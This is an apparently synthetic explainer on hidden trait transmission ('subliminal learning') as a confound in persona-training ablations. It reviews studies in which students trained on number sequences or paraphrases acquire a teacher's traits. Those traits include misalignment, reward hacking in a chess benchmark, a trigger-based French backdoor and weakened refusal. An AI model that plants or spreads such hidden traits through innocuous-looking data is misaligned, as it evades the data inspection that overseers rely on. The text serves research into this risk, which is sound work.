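# Hidden trait transmission as a confound when training sets are said to match in content

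## What a matched-content comparison is meant to show

A matched-content ablation tests how one ingredient of a language model's training data affects the model's behavior. Researchers prepare two training sets intended to be alike except for that ingredient, train a copy of the same model on each, and attribute any difference in behavior to the ingredient. Each training condition is called an arm of the experiment. The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism to find out what the part did.

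Studies of persona training usually test the effect of a description of the model's own character. Developers train on such descriptions in the hope that the model will act in keeping with them. It is hard to tell whether this works, because the training data usually also contains many examples of the desired conduct. A matched-content ablation is supposed to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the examples. It succeeds only if the arms differ in nothing else that affects behavior, and experiments since 2025 have shown that texts can differ in such ways even when they look equivalent to a careful reader.

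### Fine-tuning, teachers and students

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or part of one. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, often a few thousand prompts with a response to each. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights to make the given response slightly more probable after its prompt.

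Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. This method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the addition is a product $BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions of change the training can use. With $d = k = 4{,}000$ and $r = 8$, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

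The responses in a fine-tuning set often come from another model, called the teacher. The model that trains on the teacher's output is called the student. A teacher can also label or select examples that someone else wrote. Here, "base model" means the starting weights that the teacher and student share, though elsewhere it often means a model without chat training.

A teacher and student can start out differing by a single sentence. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), one teacher is the chat model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with a line such as "You love cats." in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). The student is the same model without that line, fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 of the teacher's outputs. The provenance of such data is the record of which model produced it, under which instructions, and with which sampling settings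 (which control how randomly each token is chosen).

Persona training is meant to give a model a particular character or self-description. Developers often describe the intended character in a document called a constitution. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open implementation, and its steps show how descriptions of a character become mixed with examples of it. The researchers wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for personas ranging from humorous to malevolent. A teacher model answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and a student model answered the same prompts without it. Preference training then pushed the student toward the teacher's answers and away from its own. Later, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers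 fine-tuned it on those.

The teacher's answers in that pipeline mostly demonstrate the character. The reflections mostly describe it, but they also demonstrate it because a model that had already taken on the persona wrote them. When the finished model behaves differently, either the descriptions or the demonstrations could be the cause.

### Description or example

If a described character changes a model's conduct, developers can write a better description to influence what the model does in situations that no training example covers. If the change comes from the examples instead, developers should put their effort there, because the description adds little.

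Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents describing a model's values changed what it learned from later examples. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), however, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about misbehaving ones led to similar scores on most chat tests. The studies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other. To find out which explanation holds for a given persona, a researcher needs an arm that keeps the examples but drops the description, and must justify the claim that the examples are the same in both arms.

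### Five meanings of "matched"

Researchers who call two training sets matched may mean that the sets share prompts and topics, show the same behavior, agree in surface statistics such as length, format and vocabulary, have the same provenance, or have the same effect on a student. Subtracting one set's result from the other's isolates the ingredient under study only if, apart from that ingredient, the two sets would move a given student's behavior by the same amount. The first four properties are easier to check, and researchers tend to offer them as evidence that the effects match. But for each of these properties, there is an experiment in which it held, or very nearly held, and the effect still differed.

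Shared prompts and topics are the weakest evidence that two training sets match in content, because the responses can still differ. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about taste in art, music and literature. Models trained on answers that expressed popular tastes behaved normally, but those trained on esoteric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This is a case of narrow-to-broad generalization, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behavior widely.

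A stricter researcher will also check that the model in the training examples behaves the same way in both sets. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets that pass this check. Both consisted of scenarios in which an AI assistant could advance its goal by unethical means, and in every transcript the assistant declined. Training on ordinary responses lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior on similar tests from 22% to 15%. For the other set, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses and removed them before training. Training on that set lowered the rate to about 3%. A reader could have seen the difference between the sets, because the instructed responses discussed ethics and values more. The check compared only the assistant's decisions, but the trained models also learned from the reasons given for them.

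A researcher can also fix the meaning of every sentence. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase the same 1,000 sentences, none of them about animals. One copy had a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, and the other had no system prompt. A judge model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that touched on the animal. The vocabularies were nearly the same. When the animal was the dolphin, the most suspicious word the researchers found was "wave", which occurred five times in the dolphin-prompted copy's paraphrases and once in the neutral set, across 10,000 samples. Yet a student trained on the dolphin-prompted copy's paraphrases named dolphins as its favorite 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on the neutral ones.

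This was subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no meaningful relation to that trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had first demonstrated it with sequences of numbers. With paraphrases, the effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for owls. The paraphrase study tested only one model, and no human raters checked the paraphrases. Its results suggest that training sets closely matched in meaning and wording can still differ greatly in effect, but not always.

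The two sets in that experiment came from differently instructed teachers, but taking both from the same source wouldn't have been sufficient either. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers to math questions, all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then trained a new model on the same answers, with the line "You always speak in Spanish." before each example. When tested without that line, the new model responded in English but still often used capitals. The answers and their source were the same both times, but the added line changed which habits the model learned.

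Selecting training examples can also transmit hidden traits. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method for choosing subsets of an existing preference dataset, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse response to each. Models trained on the chosen subsets took on particular preferences, adopted a different persona, or replied in a language that the data did not contain. The chosen examples have the same origin as the ones left out, so a useful record of provenance has to include how the researchers chose what to keep. This matters for persona studies because nearly all of them filter their data.

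Finally, two training sets that have the same effect on one student under one training recipe may have different effects on another student or under another recipe. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, and each copy applied its own explanation to other subjects. The student's base model matters too. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its trait to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which semantically broad prompts did carry traits between models. The training recipe also affects the result. In *Is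 Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the later layers of the network could reduce the spread of unsafe behavior beyond its training domain.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 40% of test scenarios. Researchers put a persona description in a teacher's system prompt and have the teacher answer a few thousand difficult requests. In some answers, the teacher also describes itself, for example as honest or as careful with other people's interests. A student trained on all of these answers misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios.

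The researchers try two controls to find out what the self-descriptions contributed. In the first, they delete the self-descriptions from the persona-prompted teacher's text and train on what remains, which gives 14%. In the second, they send the same requests to the teacher without the persona description and train on its answers, which gives 28%. A paper could call either control "matched", and this would be accurate for prompts and topics.

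| Arm | Writer of the text | Self-descriptions | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | 40% |
| Full persona training | persona-prompted teacher | present | 10% |
| Deletion control | persona-prompted teacher | deleted | 14% |
| Unprompted control | unprompted teacher | none | 28% |
| Never run | unprompted teacher | inserted | unknown |

Write $p_{st}$ for the rate of misbehavior in percent, with $s = 1$ if the text states the persona and $t = 1$ if the teacher had the persona prompt. Then $p_{11} = 10$, $p_{01} = 14$ and $p_{00} = 28$. Two effects follow, both counted as reductions in misbehavior:

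- the stated-persona effect, $S = p_{01} - p_{11} = 14 - 10 = 4$
- the teacher effect, $T = p_{00} - p_{01} = 28 - 14 = 14$

The differences that the two controls produce are

- deletion control: $p_{01} - p_{11} = S + 0 = 4$
- unprompted control: $p_{00} - p_{11} = S + T = 4 + 14 = 18$

The remaining 12 points of the total improvement, from 40 to 28, come from training on the unprompted teacher's answers, with no persona anywhere.

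The deletion control removes the sentences about the persona but keeps most of the persona's effect on the rest of the writing. A teacher instructed to be honest and careful will raise different considerations and refuse in a different tone, and readers can still see these differences after the deletion. A model-specific signal, meaning a pattern that shifts students close to the teacher in origin but has no meaning a reader could recover, would also survive. Both arms contain these differences and any such signal, so subtracting one arm's result from the other's cancels their effects. If a persona description works mainly through the teacher's writing, its measured effect will be near zero even when it causes most of the improvement.

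A small difference is also easy to miss. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) sets out the standard sample-size formulas for medical experiments. By those formulas, researchers need a little over 1,000 independent test responses per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 14% to 10%, but fewer than 100 for a drop from 28% to 10%. Researchers who chose their sample size to detect the larger drop and used the deletion control would probably report that the persona made no difference.

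The unprompted control leads to the opposite error. All 18 points seem to come from the self-descriptions, even though 14 of them appeared in a student whose training text contained none.

These directions depend on the signs of the effects. Suppose the persona prompt had made the teacher's answers vaguer, and the unprompted control had come out at 8%. Then $T = 8 - 14 = -6$, the unprompted control gives $4 - 6 = -2$, and a helpful self-description appears harmful. Deletion can also mislead, because it leaves shorter and sometimes disjointed text. If that damage lowers the student's result by 3 points, only 1 of the 4 points is due to the persona.

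Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A developer who already uses a persona-prompted teacher and is deciding whether to keep the self-descriptions in the data needs the 4-point figure, while one deciding whether to use a persona at all needs the 18-point figure. Neither figure shows whether described character, as opposed to examples of conduct, changes what a model does, because the 14-point difference may come from better examples, hidden signals, or both.

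### The missing arm and the ceiling

Calling $S$ "the" stated-persona effect assumed that self-descriptions are worth the same whoever wrote the surrounding text. The arm that nobody ran would test this, by inserting the self-descriptions into the unprompted teacher's answers. Its rate is $p_{10}$. Walter and Belo define the interaction between two treatments, on the scale of simple differences, as

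$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00},$$

which here comes to $24 - p_{10}$. If the missing arm came out at 24%, the interaction would be zero, the self-descriptions would be worth 4 points in either teacher's text, and the sums above would hold in whichever order one took the steps.

If it came out at 10%, the self-descriptions would add 18 points in the unprompted teacher's text and 4 in the persona-prompted teacher's. Stating the persona and having the persona-prompted teacher write the text would then largely substitute for each other. The unprompted control would not have exaggerated anything, because the self-descriptions would add 18 points by themselves. The three arms in the example fit both possibilities equally well.

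In the middle case, a rate of 20%, the self-descriptions would lower the rate by 8 points in one text (28 to 20) and 4 in the other (14 to 10), which looks like an interaction. But they would remove two sevenths of the remaining misbehavior in each text, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. Walter and Belo note that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another. Anyone who says that two effects "add up" therefore needs to specify the scale.

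The choice of scale matters most when the outcome is near its limit, because a misbehavior rate cannot fall below zero. Suppose the self-descriptions alone and the persona-prompted teacher alone would each cut the student's misbehavior from 28% to 8%, a drop of 20 points. Using both can cut it by at most 28 points, which is at least 12 less than the sum of their separate effects, even if the two influences act independently inside the model.

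The deletion control leaves less room to detect an effect than the unprompted one, because the persona-prompted teacher has already produced much of the possible change. With the control at 14%, a self-description could lower the rate by at most 14 points. Had the control been at 2%, the limit would have been 2 points. *Context Awareness* (2026), which studies whether persona training protects models against later harmful fine-tuning, leaves fine-tuning on insecure code out of its main results. Responses in every arm scored above 94% for alignment in that condition.

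## Experiments with number sequences

When a student trains on ordinary prose, it is hard to show that anything besides the visible content changed its behavior. Lists of numbers remove most of this difficulty, because a list such as "654, 823, 571" has no tone and no stated reasons. If a student trained on thousands of such lists acquires its teacher's fondness for owls, readable content is an unlikely cause. In terms of the worked example above, these experiments measure the teacher effect $T$ in text with no self-descriptions and almost no other readable content.

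### The original pipeline

Cloud and colleagues ran their experiments in five steps:

1. They gave the teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or through fine-tuning.
2. The teacher wrote data on a narrow subject: number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning about math problems.
3. The researchers filtered the data to remove explicit references to the trait. They also discarded number sequences that broke a strict format.
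4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on what remained.
5. They tested the student for the trait, for example by asking for its favorite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, includes a typical prompt, which lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more of at most three digits each. In another replication, *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) generated 40,000 lists, threw out any that contained words or mixed separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest.

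In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, student models acquired their teachers' preferences for several animals and trees. Students of misaligned teachers became misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning on numbers can change a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher likes, so comparing the student with the same model before training does not isolate the teacher's influence. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student of a cat-loving teacher mentioned cats in 1.2% of its answers under one choice of settings, against 9.5% for the untrained model. The teacher's love of cats is unlikely to have caused that drop. To control for such effects, Cloud and colleagues trained a second student on numbers from the original model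 without a system prompt, and this student did not show the increased preference. The unprompted control in the worked example uses the same design.

In the misalignment experiments, training on any model's reasoning might also have worsened the student's behavior. The researchers had several teachers write out reasoning for math problems and kept only examples with correct answers and no visible misalignment. The students of aligned teachers stayed aligned, while the student of a teacher trained to write insecure code became misaligned.

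Giving a teacher model a trait also disturbs the model, and perhaps any disturbance would affect its students similarly. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls* with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior toward a trait. Their vector made a teacher cheat in nearly every game of a chess benchmark that a model can win only by hacking the game. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on them cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. When the researchers steered the teacher with random vectors of the same strength, or did not steer it at all, the students' rate was at most 7.3%. Each student played only 64 episodes, but all three students of the cheating teacher reached at least 50%.

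The control with a different base model tests whether the data have a meaning that any capable model could pick up. GPT-4.1 nano's numbers did not influence Qwen2.5, which suggests that they have no such meaning. Cloud and colleagues found one exception, in which traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They think the two models probably started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the weights.

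A student from another family might also fail because it learns poorly in general. Dubiński and colleagues checked for this using a teacher they had trained to count letters. Nemotron, a student from another family, scored 9.5% at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when they trained it on counting directly, so it could learn the task.

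Hidden traits can sometimes pass between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Qwen students trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of theirs. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that data may affect other model families even when a small experiment finds no transfer.

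Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits in the data. They prompted language models to classify examples, tested whether a model could pick up a trait from examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the traits. This alone is weak evidence that the data held no readable clues, since a better reader might find some. The base-model control strengthens it, because readable clues should also have influenced students from other model families.

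### The dispute over LoRA rank

The early experiments gave inconsistent results on open models, and researchers disagreed about which training choices were responsible. Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students and kept everything else fixed, including the learning rate and the number of training examples (10,000). For students of a teacher that preferred cats, the share of answers mentioning cats was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.2% at rank 256. Preferences for other animals peaked at higher ranks but usually followed the same inverted-U curve. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did not transfer the preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which tested three models, also found that full fine-tuning failed.

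Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. If so, a researcher could avoid the problem by fine-tuning all the weights.

Feng and colleagues showed that the inverted U came from using one learning rate for every rank. In the version of LoRA that both teams used, the change to each weight matrix is a sum of $r$ simple pieces, and the learning rate limits how far each piece moves per step. Fewer pieces produce a smaller total change, so low ranks need a higher learning rate. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the shared rate of 0.0002, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. On 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

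After this tuning, some preferences transferred that had seemed unable to. Cloud and colleagues had found that a love of kangaroos or leopards did not transfer to Qwen2.5-7B. Using rank 1 and a tuned learning rate, Feng and colleagues found that the preference for kangaroos transferred in both of their runs, but the preference for leopards still did not do so reliably.

At each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. Their curve therefore shows how much of the trait a student can acquire, which may be more than it would acquire in ordinary use. Developers would more often choose the rate at which the student best predicts held-out examples. When Feng and colleagues did that, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but students of owl-loving and dog-loving teachers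 acquired little of the preference at any rank.

The advantage of the lowest ranks may also be limited to simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a backdoor, a habit that depends on a trigger, by training it to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment at different ranks, the backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it at any learning rate they tried.

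### More data

Dataset size explains much of the remaining disagreement. With 10,000 examples, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer only at low ranks, and students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000 examples, students at every rank they tested acquired it strongly, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed a million examples to transfer a preference for dogs.

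The examples have to be different from one another. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, which is nearly eight times as much training as two passes over 25,800 different lists. The higher-rank students still acquired less of the preference from the 40 passes than from the two.

Data size is also relevant to a related disagreement about the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for all weights, while Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The table shows the main results for full fine-tuning and for plain SGD.

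| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Student training | Different examples | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | system prompt | full fine-tuning | 10,000 | none |
| Feng and colleagues | system prompt | full fine-tuning | 25,800 | 3% name cats |
| Feng and colleagues | system prompt | full fine-tuning | 500,000 | strong for cats |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | steering vector | full fine-tuning | 10,000 | yes |
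| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | system prompt | LoRA with SGD | 10,000 | none |
| Nief and colleagues | system prompt | LoRA with SGD | 10,000 | similar to AdamW |
| Feng and colleagues | system prompt | LoRA with SGD | 10,000, repeated | none |
| Feng and colleagues | system prompt | LoRA with SGD | 100,000 | yes |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | steering vector | LoRA with SGD | 10,000 | yes |

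The results for full fine-tuning consistently suggest that transfer needs either much more data or a teacher whose trait leaves a stronger signal. The results for SGD are less consistent. Nief and colleagues obtained transfer from a dataset of the size that failed elsewhere, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier success with SGD.

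### Why weight penalties strengthen transfer

A weight penalty limits how far training moves a model. In LoRA, it does this by shrinking the trained numbers toward zero after every step, which makes the addition to the original weights smaller. Feng and colleagues mainly used two kinds. With learning rate $\eta$, penalty strength $\lambda$ and any trained number $\theta$, these are

$$\text{L2:}\quad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\qquad \text{L1:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(\theta)\,\max(|\theta|-\eta\lambda,\;0).$$

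The L2 penalty shrinks every number by the same proportion. The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each number's size and sets the smallest to zero. Developers use penalties like these to stop fine-tuning from changing a model more than it has to, but in this experiment they increased the transmission of a hidden trait. Without a penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher named cats 0% of the time. With a tuned penalty, the rate was 78% for L2 and 80% for L1.

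The likely reason is that a student can fit the teacher's lists in more than one way. It can memorize them through many small adjustments that each help with a few lists, or it can make a single adjustment that helps a little with every list. Since the teacher wrote all the lists under the same prompt, becoming more like a cat-loving model helps with all of them.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that one shared adjustment of size 1 would fit 10,000 lists as well as 10,000 separate adjustments of size 0.1. An L2 penalty favors solutions with a small sum of squares, which is 1 for the shared adjustment and $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$ for the separate ones. Without a penalty, training may settle on either solution or a mixture, but the L2 penalty is 100 times larger for memorizing the lists with separate adjustments.

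The same reasoning would explain the effects of rank and data size. A low-rank student has less capacity for separate adjustments. With 500,000 different lists, the sum of squares in the example would be 5,000 for the separate adjustments and still 1 for the shared one. Repeating a list does not increase the sum of squares needed to memorize it.

Feng and colleagues offer this preference for simple solutions as a hypothesis, with some direct evidence. They broke each student's weight changes into separate directions and measured how many directions the change was spread over. The L2 penalty reduced the effective number of directions in the rank-128 student from 36.6 to 1.4. When they kept only the strongest direction in each weight matrix, the student still named cats 72% of the time. However, a student fully fine-tuned on a million examples acquired a strong preference for owls through changes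 spread over more than 1,900 directions, so transfer does not require a concentrated change. This analysis used one run per setting.

### Probabilities or sampled text

Several of the strongest results come from students that learned from more than the teacher's text. In the chess experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the students to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. Those probabilities include information about tokens that the teacher could have written but did not. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that some transfer is expected under such training, and that transfer is more surprising when the student sees only the sampled text.

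The French backdoor experiment shows how much results can differ between training on probabilities and training on sampled numbers. Students that learned from probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of questions with female names from the teacher's training set, and never on questions with male names or no names. The researchers had kept only the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher, which may have strengthened the effect. A student trained only on sampled numbers gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million sequences. It peaked at 17.0% with 4.5 million sequences and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The results from sampled numbers are the better guide to persona data, which usually consist of sampled text.

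### The prompt and the question used in the test

A student can carry a trait that appears only under certain prompts. Qwen models normally run with a default system prompt that names Qwen and its maker. Nief and colleagues trained students of a wolf-loving teacher with this prompt, a version naming ChatGPT, or an empty prompt, then tested each student under all three. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention wolves at LoRA rank 32. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

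| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt mentioned wolves in about half of its answers under that prompt and in 12.9% under the empty one. The 12.9% is above the baseline but may not reflect any transfer. Under the empty prompt, the student's rate stayed between about 11% and 13% at every rank from 2 to 256, even at rank 2, where its rate under the Qwen prompt was only 1.0%. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt had almost the same rates under the empty prompt. Qwen probably mentions wolves about this often without a system prompt, but confirming this would require testing a control student under the empty prompt.

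Using the same prompt in training and testing does not guarantee transfer either. Students of an owl-loving teacher mentioned owls in at most 1.5% of their answers when both stages used the ChatGPT prompt, compared with up to 21.4% when both used the Qwen prompt.

Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular tokens by switching the LoRA addition on and off at different places in the prompt. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen", but lost it when the addition was active everywhere except there. Students trained with an empty prompt relied similarly on the formatting tokens around every message. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* also reports that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, can disrupt transfer.

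Test results depend on the question as well as the prompt. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Some of Nief and colleagues' students whose teacher preferred wolves came to prefer the wolverine, and it is unclear how a test should count that. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can move further toward a related trait than toward the teacher's own.

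Some traits are easier to detect in a model's probabilities or internal activations than in its answers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained 56 students on numbers alone and examined how they represented unrelated images. In 53 of them, the representations had moved toward the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated the trait. Students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favorite, while students of an owl-loving teacher did so in 9% of answers. But the owl-hating teacher's students still gave "owl" a higher probability than the untrained model did.

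### Null results and unequal arms

A failure to find hidden transfer therefore applies only to the combination of LoRA rank, learning rate, data size and test prompt that was used. A team might fully fine-tune a model on 10,000 examples from a persona-prompted teacher, find no hidden effect, and conclude that the teacher is safe to use. If the team then trains the final model with LoRA, or on a million examples from the same teacher, the earlier result is weak evidence of safety. The result also depends on the test prompts, since the students with the French backdoor would have passed any test that contained no female names.

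Differences in training settings can also produce a false difference between arms. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the same 25,800 examples led to a preference of 87% or 3%, depending on how the researchers trained the student. Two arms with identical data could differ by 84 percentage points, and inspecting the data would not show why.

Researchers can introduce such differences unintentionally. Suppose a filter for mentions of the persona removes half of the persona arm but almost nothing from the control arm. The arms then have different numbers of unique examples, and hidden traits transfer more weakly from the smaller set. Repeating the smaller set until both arms have the same number of training steps would not restore the match. Randomly cutting the larger set to the size of the smaller one would be better. Tuning each arm separately for the lowest prediction error can cause a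 similar problem if it leads to different learning rates.

Using the same settings in both arms makes the comparison fair for that recipe, but the size of the difference may change under another recipe. The ablation should use the final model's recipe if it is known. Otherwise, a second run at a different rank and data size would show how much the result depends on the recipe.

### How large the effects are

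Favorite-animal tests can give very large figures because the untrained model rarely names the animal and the question asks for it directly. Effects on other kinds of behavior are often smaller. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examined a teacher's preference for one multiple-choice answer letter, such as B. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts of less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Phi-3-medium, the researchers found that the bias was clearly represented inside the model but did not affect which letters it chose.

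This kind of bias could distort a persona study that uses multiple-choice tests. If the well-behaved answer is more often B, a student model that has only picked up a bias toward B will appear to have better character. Shuffling the answer order for each question prevents this.

Steered teachers tend to have stronger and more consistent effects than prompted ones. Morgulis and Hewitt compared the two methods across four models, nine animals and eight longer statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". For the animals, steered teachers had a meaningful effect in all four models, but prompted teachers did in only one. The longer statements transferred only from steered teachers. Students rarely produced those statements outright, but gave them a higher probability. Even with steering, a trait could transfer strongly in one run and hardly at all in another.

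When Feng and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with steered teachers, transfer was about equal at all LoRA ranks from 1 to 256. So the steep decline with rank that they found with prompted teachers is not a general property of subliminal learning.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a steered teacher's change reaches its student. They weakened teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests and had them answer harmless prompts in ordinary text. A control student learned from the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

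$$\tau = \frac{\text{steered teacher's student} - \text{control student}}{\text{steered teacher} - \text{unsteered teacher}},$$

where each term is a rate of unsafe responses. A ratio of 0 means that none of the change passed on, and 1 means that all of it did. For Llama-2, the ratio was near zero until the steering became strong, and then between 0.25 and 0.32. For Qwen2.5, it rose with the strength of the steering to 0.61. With very weak steering, the teacher's own rate changed by only a few points, so small random differences could make the ratio almost anything. The study also had no teachers steered with random vectors, so it cannot separate the effect of weakened refusal from that of disturbing the teacher in general.

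## Why unrelated data can carry a trait

A model uses the same weights to continue a list of numbers and to name its favorite animal, so training on numbers can easily change its answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains why the change would favor the teacher's favorite animal. If a student and its teacher share their starting weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the data are about.

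### One training step

Squared error keeps the algebra short, and Zhang and Chen (2026) derive the same expression in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. The student starts at the base model's weights, $\theta_0$, and the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For a given set of training inputs, $J$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the model's output $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$.

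Suppose training changes the student's weights by $\delta$. The remaining error is then

$$L(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert J\delta - J\Delta \rVert^2.$$

At the start $\delta = 0$, and the gradient of $L$ is $-J^\top J\Delta$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the first step is $\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta$. Its inner product with the teacher's displacement is

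$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A positive value means the step points partly in the teacher's direction. The value is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$, which happens when the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on the training inputs. This holds whatever the subject of those inputs.

Suppose a model has two weights and a single training input, and its output on that input is the sum of the weights. Then $J = (1, 1)$. Let the teacher differ from the base model by $\Delta = (0.2, 0)$, and let the trait depend only on the first weight. The teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. With $\eta = 0.5$, the student's step is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1)$. This moves the first weight halfway to the teacher's value, although the student was trained only on the sum.

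### What the theorem leaves open

After that step, the student's output has risen by 0.2 and matches the teacher's exactly, so more training on the same input would change nothing. The student now has half of the trait and a change in the second weight that the teacher never had.

Other traits can turn out differently. Let $g$ be the direction in weight space that increases some trait fastest. The first step changes that trait by about

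$$g^\top\delta = \eta\,(Jg)^\top(J\Delta).$$

The student's trait grows if increasing it would affect the training outputs in much the same way as the teacher's change did, and shrinks if the effects are opposite. In the example, suppose the trait is the first weight minus twice the second, so that $g = (1, -2)$. The teacher's trait rises by 0.2, but the student's falls by 0.1. The theorem guarantees that the student moves toward the teacher overall, but not that any particular trait, such as a preference for owls, will grow.

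The step also has to be small. With $\eta = 2$, the student would move by $(0.4, 0.4)$ and finish farther from the teacher than it began.

It also matters that the student and teacher start from the same weights. Suppose another student begins at $(0, 0.5)$, measured from the base model. Its output is 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.2, so with $\eta = 0.5$ it moves by $(-0.15, -0.15)$, which takes its first weight away from the teacher's. Separately trained networks have a further problem, because the same weight may have a different function in each.

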